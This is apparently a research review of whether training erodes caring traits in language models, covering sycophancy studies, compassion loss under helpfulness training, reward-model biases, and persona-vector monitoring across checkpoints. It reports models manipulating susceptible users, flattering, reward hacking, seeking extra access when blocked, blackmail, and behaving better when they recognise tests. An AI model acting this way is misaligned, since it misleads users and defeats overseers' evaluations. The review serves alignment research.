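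Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings makes a model better or only more convincing. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were correct no more often than before. But people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead them.

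Williams and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, as in the last two columns of the table above. Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings in which manipulation would earn positive feedback, the result shows that a model can learn this behavior, but not how often commercial training teaches it.

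Commercial training did produce a milder failure in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

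A company that uses approval both to train a model and to check it will tend to miss approval-seeking, as OpenAI did before it released this update. Automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update within days.

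The episode is also mildly encouraging because it suggests that the outcome depended on how the company weighted the parts of the reward. One part had apparently been restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it.

### Sycophancy that begins before the ratings

Most sycophancy may not come from ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at every stage of training, using three sets of questions. The first measures how often a model changes a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how readily it flatters or reassures people who ask for advice. In the third, the user describes their opinions and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model with no tendency to agree would side with the user half the time.

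| Model | Base model | After imitation | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The base models already agreed with the user more than 70% of the time. This tendency comes from human text, as care does, perhaps because people often write for readers who share their views. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and question set, by 4.2 points on average.

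OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference tuning had ended. Yang and colleagues don't explain the increase. Hitchhiking is one possible explanation, if the answers that follow instructions best also tend to be the most agreeable. On the same questions, Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in that stage.

These results don't rule out human ratings as a cause of approval-seeking. In all three models' preference data, the answers that raters or AI judges preferred were, on average, more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, as measured from the models' internal activity. Much of the text that the models imitated also came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so they may have picked up some of their approval-seeking from that text. Preference tuning on a fixed set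 of answers is also a weaker test of Cotra's argument than a long training run in which a capable model can search for whatever pleases its raters.

Sycophancy remains common in much more capable models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight leading models over ten-turn conversations. They scored yielding separately from failing to acknowledge what the user was going through. In 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of yielding or flattery ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

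Coldness was rare by comparison. Seven of the eight models failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in at most 5.5% of the 110 scenarios that tested this. The exception was Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, at 26.4%. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply and coldness rose:

| Model | Sycophancy: usual, accuracy first | Coldness: usual, accuracy first |
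|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4%, 7.4% | 5.5%, 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4%, 3.1% | 0.9%, 15.5% |

A third set of instructions called for both firmness and proportionate warmth, as a considerate friend would show. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models tested, with at most two cold responses in 110 scenarios. The researchers had tuned these instructions against their own scoring rules, so the improvement may not carry over to other tests. Still, the models could evidently combine warmth with honesty when asked, so their usual sycophancy looks more like a default that suppresses honest care than a sign that training has removed it.

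### Compassion after helpfulness training

Unlike these studies, *Helpfulness Hurts* by Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) follows a caring trait, compassion for animals, through training. They midtrained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion, then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or coding. Two copies learned by imitating 5,000 example answers each, and two others by reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts each.

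The test used 30 questions in English, and another model scored the answers. In one question, a rancher considering a cull asks how to manage wild horses. The model trained to imitate helpful answers explained the logistics and the cost, and scored 0%. The model trained to imitate coding answers scored 100%. It too called culling perhaps the most effective option, but it noted that killing the horses humanely is difficult and suggested fertility control.

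| Training after the compassion documents | Compassion score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | |
| Imitation, helpfulness | 35.7% | −24.5 |
| Imitation, coding | 65.2% | +5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% | −44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, coding | 30.3% | −29.9 |

The gain after imitating coding answers was not statistically significant, but the other three changes were. With both methods, helpfulness training did more damage than coding training, the opposite of what we would expect on the hopeful view. Seawell and colleagues suggest that raters seldom reward a concern that the user didn't raise, so a model that learns to please users stops raising it. Approval-seeking is especially likely to reduce compassion for animals because animals can't rate answers. However, the study didn't measure sycophancy, and interference between helpfulness training and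 the compassion documents could have had the same effect.

The coding result is more surprising, since reinforcement learning on coding caused a loss two-thirds as large as reinforcement learning on helpfulness did. A learned reward model scored the coding answers too, so this result isn't evidence about unit tests or other verifiable rewards. That reward model was also different from the one used for helpfulness, so the difference between the two losses could reflect the reward models as well as the subject matter.

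Some of the lost compassion may have been a general loss of quality. On a separate test of moral reasoning in three languages, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored 28.0% and 25.9%, about half what the models trained by imitation scored. The model that had imitated helpful answers also scored only 22% on the compassion test's control questions, down from 56% before the training, and 2 of the 20 answers the researchers checked were partly incoherent.

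The evidence that helpfulness training harms moral reasoning in general is weaker still. On the same 67 English questions, the model that had imitated coding answers led by 25.5 points in one run but only 2.8 in another, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

The large losses from reinforcement learning also conflict with the earlier finding that it usually causes less forgetting than imitation. The setup may explain this, since the runs started from a model that had never learned to answer as an assistant, used learned reward models and made only three attempts per prompt. The experiment is a warning that a short run with a reward based on human preferences can badly weaken an installed caring trait, even with a KL penalty (β = 0.1). It doesn't show that such losses are typical, or that care for people inherited from pretraining would weaken as much.

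### Rewarding benefit instead of approval

OpenAI obtained nearly the opposite result by changing what the reward measured. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in June 2026, describes the experiment. They wrote synthetic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about serious harm. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same computing power.

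The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of good conduct and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 points higher on average. It became less sycophantic, less deceptive and less prone to reward hacking. When all the extra conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

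One published example shows how rewarding benefit differs from rewarding approval. A user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, while home alone. They say they don't need a doctor and ask for calming films. The comparison model lists films. The model trained on beneficial traits first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, then suggests films. This user might well have rated the comparison model's answer higher.

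The most informative control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. So practice with people's problems strengthened good conduct only when the reward depended on whether the answer served the people involved. Rewarding helpfulness didn't noticeably harm the model either, perhaps because it applied to only 5% of the training.

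The good conduct also held up better when Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to play a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally well to instructions to be a good adviser, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

In another test, the researchers trained models to give harmful medical advice. On a set of general alignment questions, the score of the model with beneficial-trait training fell by 0.07 points, compared with 0.46 for a model that had been through no reinforcement learning. Because the second model had also missed the standard training, the result can't show which part of the reinforcement learning protected the first. The researchers point out that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench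 some good behaviour whatever it teaches. If so, long training could make a trait harder to remove later, as long as the trait survived that training.

More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. In cases where neither model refused, the model with the extra training still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

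None of this proves that the model cares. Its reward still depended on how an answer looked to a grader, so Cotra's argument applies to written criteria as well as to human raters. The model gained an average of 3.6 points on the 16 tests based on real users' conversations and about 11.5 points on the other 37, which were artificial. The artificial tests may have left more room for improvement, but the model may also have behaved better when a prompt looked like a test.

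### Reward models with inherited values

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it too starts with dispositions learned from human text and doesn't get all its preferences from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

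Reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same human preferences, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same differences before preference training.

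Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see whether more human judgments would remove the gap. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000, it largely disappeared between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's reward models retained a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

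Pretraining can therefore shape both a model's starting dispositions and the grader that determines which of them are rewarded. If the grader has inherited a preference for considerate answers, it could give care a positive δ even where the raters' choices provide little evidence about it. It could equally reward agreement because of an inherited preference for it. A preference for the word "love" is also very different from a preference for answers that help people, so this is a reason to examine what a reward model favors, but not evidence that it protects care.

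### How to tell care from approval-seeking

High ratings can't distinguish care from approval-seeking, because both produce them. A simple model of choice shows what kind of test could. Suppose a considerate answer benefits the person by $\Delta B$ more than the alternative and wins $\Delta A$ more approval, and that the model's log-odds of giving it are

$$\ell = w_B\,\Delta B + w_A\,\Delta A$$

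Suppose a caring model gives weight $w_B = 4$ to how much an answer benefits the person and $w_A = 0$ to how welcome it is, while an approval-seeking model has the two weights swapped. If the considerate answer is better for the person by 0.5 and more welcome by 0.5, both models give it 88% of the time, so no number of such cases can distinguish them. If it is better for the person by 0.5 but less welcome by 0.5, the caring model still gives it 88% of the time, while the approval-seeking model gives it only 12% of the time.

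A useful test therefore has to vary benefit and approval independently. Several kinds of case would do this:

- The person affected isn't the one giving the rating. A landlord might ask for a letter that would mislead a tenant about their rights. A caring model would protect the tenant, who will never see the conversation.
- The rater's tastes change but the person's interests don't. If the model learns that a user dislikes warnings, care might make the warning about seizures shorter and more tactful. Approval-seeking would leave it out.
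- The benefit comes long after the rating, as when a student learns more from finding their own mistake than from a finished essay.
- Nobody is likely to notice the considerate act, such as removing customers' addresses from a log file that no one reviews.

The sycophancy scores in *FIGS* cover part of this, since the simulated user often presses for an answer that the evidence doesn't support. But standing firm doesn't prove that a model cares about the user, because an indifferent model would do the same, and so would an approval-seeking model that expected its rater to value accuracy. Researchers also have to construct conflicts between care and approval deliberately, because if these make up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 200 would contain only about two.

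A capable approval-seeker could still pass if it realised that the researchers wanted to see care. Cotra expects this of a model like Alex, and such a model may only learn from better behavioural tests what to display. Internal measurements might help. Yang and colleagues studied three models and found a direction in each one's activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user. Adding it made two of the models much more sycophantic in open-ended answers. Researchers could check whether that direction is also active when a model gives considerate advice. But Yang and colleagues found it by comparing answers that agree with the user to answers that disagree, so it might not be active when a model wins approval by seeming principled.

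## How to track a trait across training checkpoints

To find out whether a trait is wearing away, a researcher has to save copies of the model during training and score each one the same way. Most experiments so far compare a model only before and after training. From those two scores, a researcher can't tell whether a trait fell and then levelled off or was still falling when training stopped.

### Testing what the model does

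The simplest method is to give each checkpoint the same prompts and score the answers the same way. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* to track how OLMo-3-7B gives personal advice. They gave 1,652 situations to four published checkpoints, and a second model sorted the replies into five styles. One style, "Healer", comforts people while helping them think for themselves. It made up 26.9% of replies from the base model, 70.2% after imitation training, 78.2% after preference tuning and 74.0% in the final version.

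The last change, a fall of 4.2 points, is nearly three standard errors, so the choice of situations probably doesn't explain it. But it comes from a single training run, and a caring adviser wouldn't always offer comfort.

A researcher can also let the model choose between tasks. Suppose it can either rewrite a hospital leaflet that patients keep misreading or speed up a chess program. If $u_i$ is the strength of the model's preference for task $i$, a standard model of choice is

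$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = u_i - u_j$$

If the model picks the leaflet 73% of the time at the start of training and 62% later, the difference in preference has fallen from about 1.0 to 0.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, has a section on task preferences.

A fall like this wouldn't prove that the model cares less about patients, because long training on coding might make it prefer code. A better test would let the model choose between two equally hard bugs, one that overcharges customers and one that affects nobody. The model should then have to fix the bug it picks, since Baines and colleagues found that a model can endorse a principle in conversation and ignore it in its work.

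### Measuring a trait inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the situations a researcher has thought of. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait in the network's activations instead. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as Lambert explains. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, apply it as follows:

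1. Write one set of prompts that brings out the trait and another that brings out its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions with both sets. They used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction for each trait.
3. Have a second model discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
4. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens in each group of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

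The result is a direction, and a checkpoint's score is how far its activations lie along it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}, \qquad s_k = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_k\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ are the two averages, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_k$ is the average activation of checkpoint $k$ on a separate, fixed set of neutral prompts. Suppose a network had only two activations. If answers that show concern average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0) and the score is the first number. If the average activation on the neutral prompts then changes from (2.6, 4) at one checkpoint to (2.2, 5) at a later one, the score falls by 0.4, because the second number doesn't affect it.

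In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used scores of this kind to monitor models for misalignment. They computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, from each model before training. Every ten steps, they scored the new checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, using the activations just before the model began its answer. They then trained a small statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the changes in all seven scores.

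Nghiem and colleagues tested the statistical model on 468 checkpoints from datasets they hadn't used to fit it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2% of the safe ones. A single persona vector for evil missed 8 and raised false alarms on 25.5%. The alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour, so the method gives little advance warning, but it takes little compute and can help decide which checkpoints to test fully. All the training was imitation learning, and they leave open whether the method works for reinforcement learning.

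The Assistant Axis measures something broader, which is how far a network is acting as its usual assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the activations for each role $r$ that a model fully adopted. They then subtracted the mean of those $R$ averages from the average for the model's ordinary answers:

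$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_r$$

Lu and colleagues scored each turn of a conversation by projecting the model's activations onto this axis. A researcher could score a checkpoint by averaging these scores over a set of conversations. The set has to be the same for every checkpoint because the user's latest message strongly affects the score. Models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code and drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable.

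The axis doesn't measure kindness. The angel and demon roles were at a similar distance from the assistant, although the demon role led to more harmful answers. If long training turned a considerate assistant into an efficient but indifferent one, its score on this axis might hardly change.

### When the score and the trait part ways

A base model has no single character to score, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a person called Alex and asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. This measures how well a base model can portray a trait, but the care it gets from pretraining also depends on how often its characters show the trait without being prompted. To estimate how often, a researcher could sample continuations of diaries, news stories and conversations with an AI, and report the results for each kind of text separately. It is simpler to start from a model that already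 answers as an assistant, but some of its care will have come from post-training.

A model that learns to recognise tests can distort the results more seriously. Suppose it shows concern in 95% of the tests it recognises and 80% of the others, and that during training the share it recognises rises from 20% to 80%. Its score rises from 83% to 92%, even though its behaviour in each kind of test hasn't changed. If its rate of concern in unrecognised tests fell to 70%, its score would still rise to 90%.

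Test recognition already limits what evaluators can conclude about leading models. Apollo Research found more of it in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reports that Apollo therefore said low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages saying that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

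Researchers can estimate how often the model recognizes that it is being tested at each checkpoint, and compare scores on the tests it seems to take for real work. The system card for Mythos Preview also describes measuring test awareness that the model doesn't mention and inhibiting the internal representations behind it.

Internal measures have their own weakness, because the meaning of a direction can change during training. In OLMo-3-7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, but the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction). The model's portrayals of evil also came to include more sadism.

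If a model's concern stays equally strong but the direction representing it rotates to a cosine of 0.6 with the original, a score on the original direction will fall by 40%. Recomputing the direction at each checkpoint avoids this error, but it puts the scores on different scales and may hide a real change. The safest course is to report both scores and the cosine, and to check that adding the original vector still brings out the trait.

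Early vectors passed this check in OLMo-3-7B and could still steer the finished model. The vectors for evil and sycophancy lost some of their steering effect, mostly during preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added little to that loss. This is mildly reassuring evidence that directions stay stable under a fairly modest amount of such reinforcement learning. But it shows how far a researcher can push the model toward a trait, which may differ from how often the model shows the trait without steering.

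Activations can also move without much change in behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe advice about extreme sports. Training on safe advice moved the Llama model 72% as far along the seven directions as training on dangerous advice did, yet at most 0.46% of the answers from any model trained on safe advice were misaligned. Kumar and colleagues found that training a model to imitate human advice could make the right approach easier to read from its activations while its replies got worse.

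A judge can make a trait appear to change when it hasn't. When Kumar and colleagues scored the OLMo checkpoints with three judges, the scores from all three showed comforting replies becoming more common after pretraining, but only one judge's scores showed a decline in the variety of styles. Suppose a judge detects concern in 95% of the answers that show it and wrongly detects it in 10% of the rest. A model that shows concern in 90% of its answers will score 86.5%. If later checkpoints give terser answers and the judge then detects only 90% of real cases, the score falls to 82% with no change in the trait. People who don't know which checkpoint wrote each answer should therefore check a sample from every stage.

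The judge should also be independent of the reward. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a Gemma model choose the best of 64 replies by its own scores. When a Qwen model scored the results, the improvement in how well the advice matched the style of a human reply was only 28% as large as by Gemma's scores, and the improvement in quality was 56% as large.

### A worked example of a study

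Suppose a model that repairs billing software has two considerate habits, each appearing in 90% of its attempts. It finishes by noting who the bug harmed, and it warns the company when files expose personal data. A researcher wants to know whether long reinforcement learning wears away habits that don't affect reward, or only habits that lower it.

The reward is 1 if the repair passes its tests and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length or time. In half of the runs, the program also subtracts 0.02 whenever the closing note appears, and in the other half it subtracts 0.02 whenever the warning appears. Each habit is therefore reward-conflicting in some runs and reward-orthogonal in others, so the researcher can separate the effect of the reward from any difference in how easily the habits are lost.

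Half of the runs of each type use a KL penalty with β = 0.04, and the rest use none. All runs use the same starting model, tasks and learning rate. They don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so could magnify the small deduction. Before training, the researcher checks that attempts with and without each habit pass equally often, since a habit that goes with careful work would otherwise spread or fade along with it.

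With the penalty, the δ/β formula predicts that the conflicting habit will fall from 90% to about 85%.

| Habit | With the KL penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored by the reward | stays at 90% | stays at 90%, apart from drift |
| Costs 0.02 | falls to about 85%, then levels off | keeps falling |

To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, the researcher needs enough prompts to tell it from chance. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number needed at each of two checkpoints is

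$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.90(0.10)+0.85(0.15)\big]}{(0.90-0.85)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.2175}{0.0025} \approx 682$$

This assumes different prompts at each checkpoint. Using the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. If 8% of the prompts lose the habit between the two checkpoints and 3% gain it, the 0.2175 becomes 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and about 340 prompts are enough. Ten answers to each of 68 prompts would not be enough, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

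More prompts can't make up for having only one training run. Mao and colleagues' runs with random rewards ended with very different accuracies even when they started from the same checkpoint. Suppose the change in a habit typically varies by 4 percentage points from run to run, and testing with 680 prompts adds an error of 1.8 points. The number of runs needed to detect an average fall of 5 points is then roughly

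$$R = \frac{7.84\,(4^2+1.8^2)}{5^2} \approx 6$$

The researcher actually needs eight or nine runs in each group, because the variation has to be estimated from the same few runs. Ten runs with the KL penalty and ten without would leave a small margin. Testing the starting model and then each run after 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps gives 81 checkpoints and about 55,000 answers to score. The researcher should choose the first and last checkpoints as the main comparison in advance, so that nobody can pick the most striking pair afterwards.

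The researcher should score the same checkpoints on ordinary conversations, unfamiliar agent tasks, and persona vectors for both habits. Before the main runs, it would also help to train one copy of the model to show each habit slightly less often, to check that these measures can detect the change.

If the ignored habit declined both with and without the KL penalty, that would be good evidence that a trait can erode without being penalised, although interference from the penalised habit could also explain the decline. A few extra runs that penalise neither habit would test for this interference. If the ignored habit declined only without the KL penalty, competition between equally successful ways of working would be a more likely explanation. A habit that disappeared might be suppressed rather than removed, so the last checkpoint should also go through retraining and steering tests.

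### What laboratories publish about training

Laboratories mostly publish alignment scores for finished models. The Mythos Preview system card states that all evaluations are of the final snapshot unless it says otherwise. It also describes some misconduct by earlier snapshots and the monitoring of behaviour and internal activations during reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore has some of the data needed to plot a trait over training, but the plot would also need repeated scores on the same test, which examples of misconduct don't provide.

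Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model reports that monitors found the model sometimes hacked its reward during training or tried to get more access when something blocked it. Anthropic saw no clear cases of deceptive or very surprising actions except ones roughly aimed at solving the task. Monitoring of this kind could easily miss erosion, because a monitor would not flag a model for no longer mentioning the overcharged customers.

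Anthropic's list of possible sources of misalignment has a similar emphasis. It includes bad behaviour that a model learns in pretraining and that post-training doesn't weaken enough, which Anthropic believes is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models. It has no separate category for the loss of good behaviour learned in pretraining. The closest category is "proxy misalignment", where training examples that each look harmless together produce a bad tendency.

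Published comparisons of newer models are often between one release and the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 includes an alignment risk update, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as a "delta", a set of changes from an earlier assessment.

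Comparing releases can't establish whether reinforcement learning eroded a trait, because the releases may also differ in pretraining and safety training. Later training can also hide a loss. Suppose a model's score for concern for users falls from 90% to 75% during training on coding tasks, and safety training then brings it back to 90%. The finished model would score the same as one that never lost the trait. But if the next model had twice as much coding training and the same amount of safety training, its score might not fully recover.

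Anthropic and OpenAI both test some models before they are finished. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff, and OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Reviews like these can stop a dangerous model, but a single test doesn't show whether a trait is growing stronger or weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. The closest published work to tracking a trait across training is still OpenAI's midtraining study, which scored experimental models repeatedly during reinforcement learning.

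In one comparison, published in August 2026, Anthropic took an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training and had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix its alignment failures. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's scores and perfect ones. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% of that gap.

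Anthropic did not test whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The repaired checkpoint would be a good starting point for that test because it scored close to the released model on alignment after far less alignment training. Training both models on coding for the same long run, and repeating the alignment tests at intervals, would show whether the repaired checkpoint loses its alignment gains sooner.
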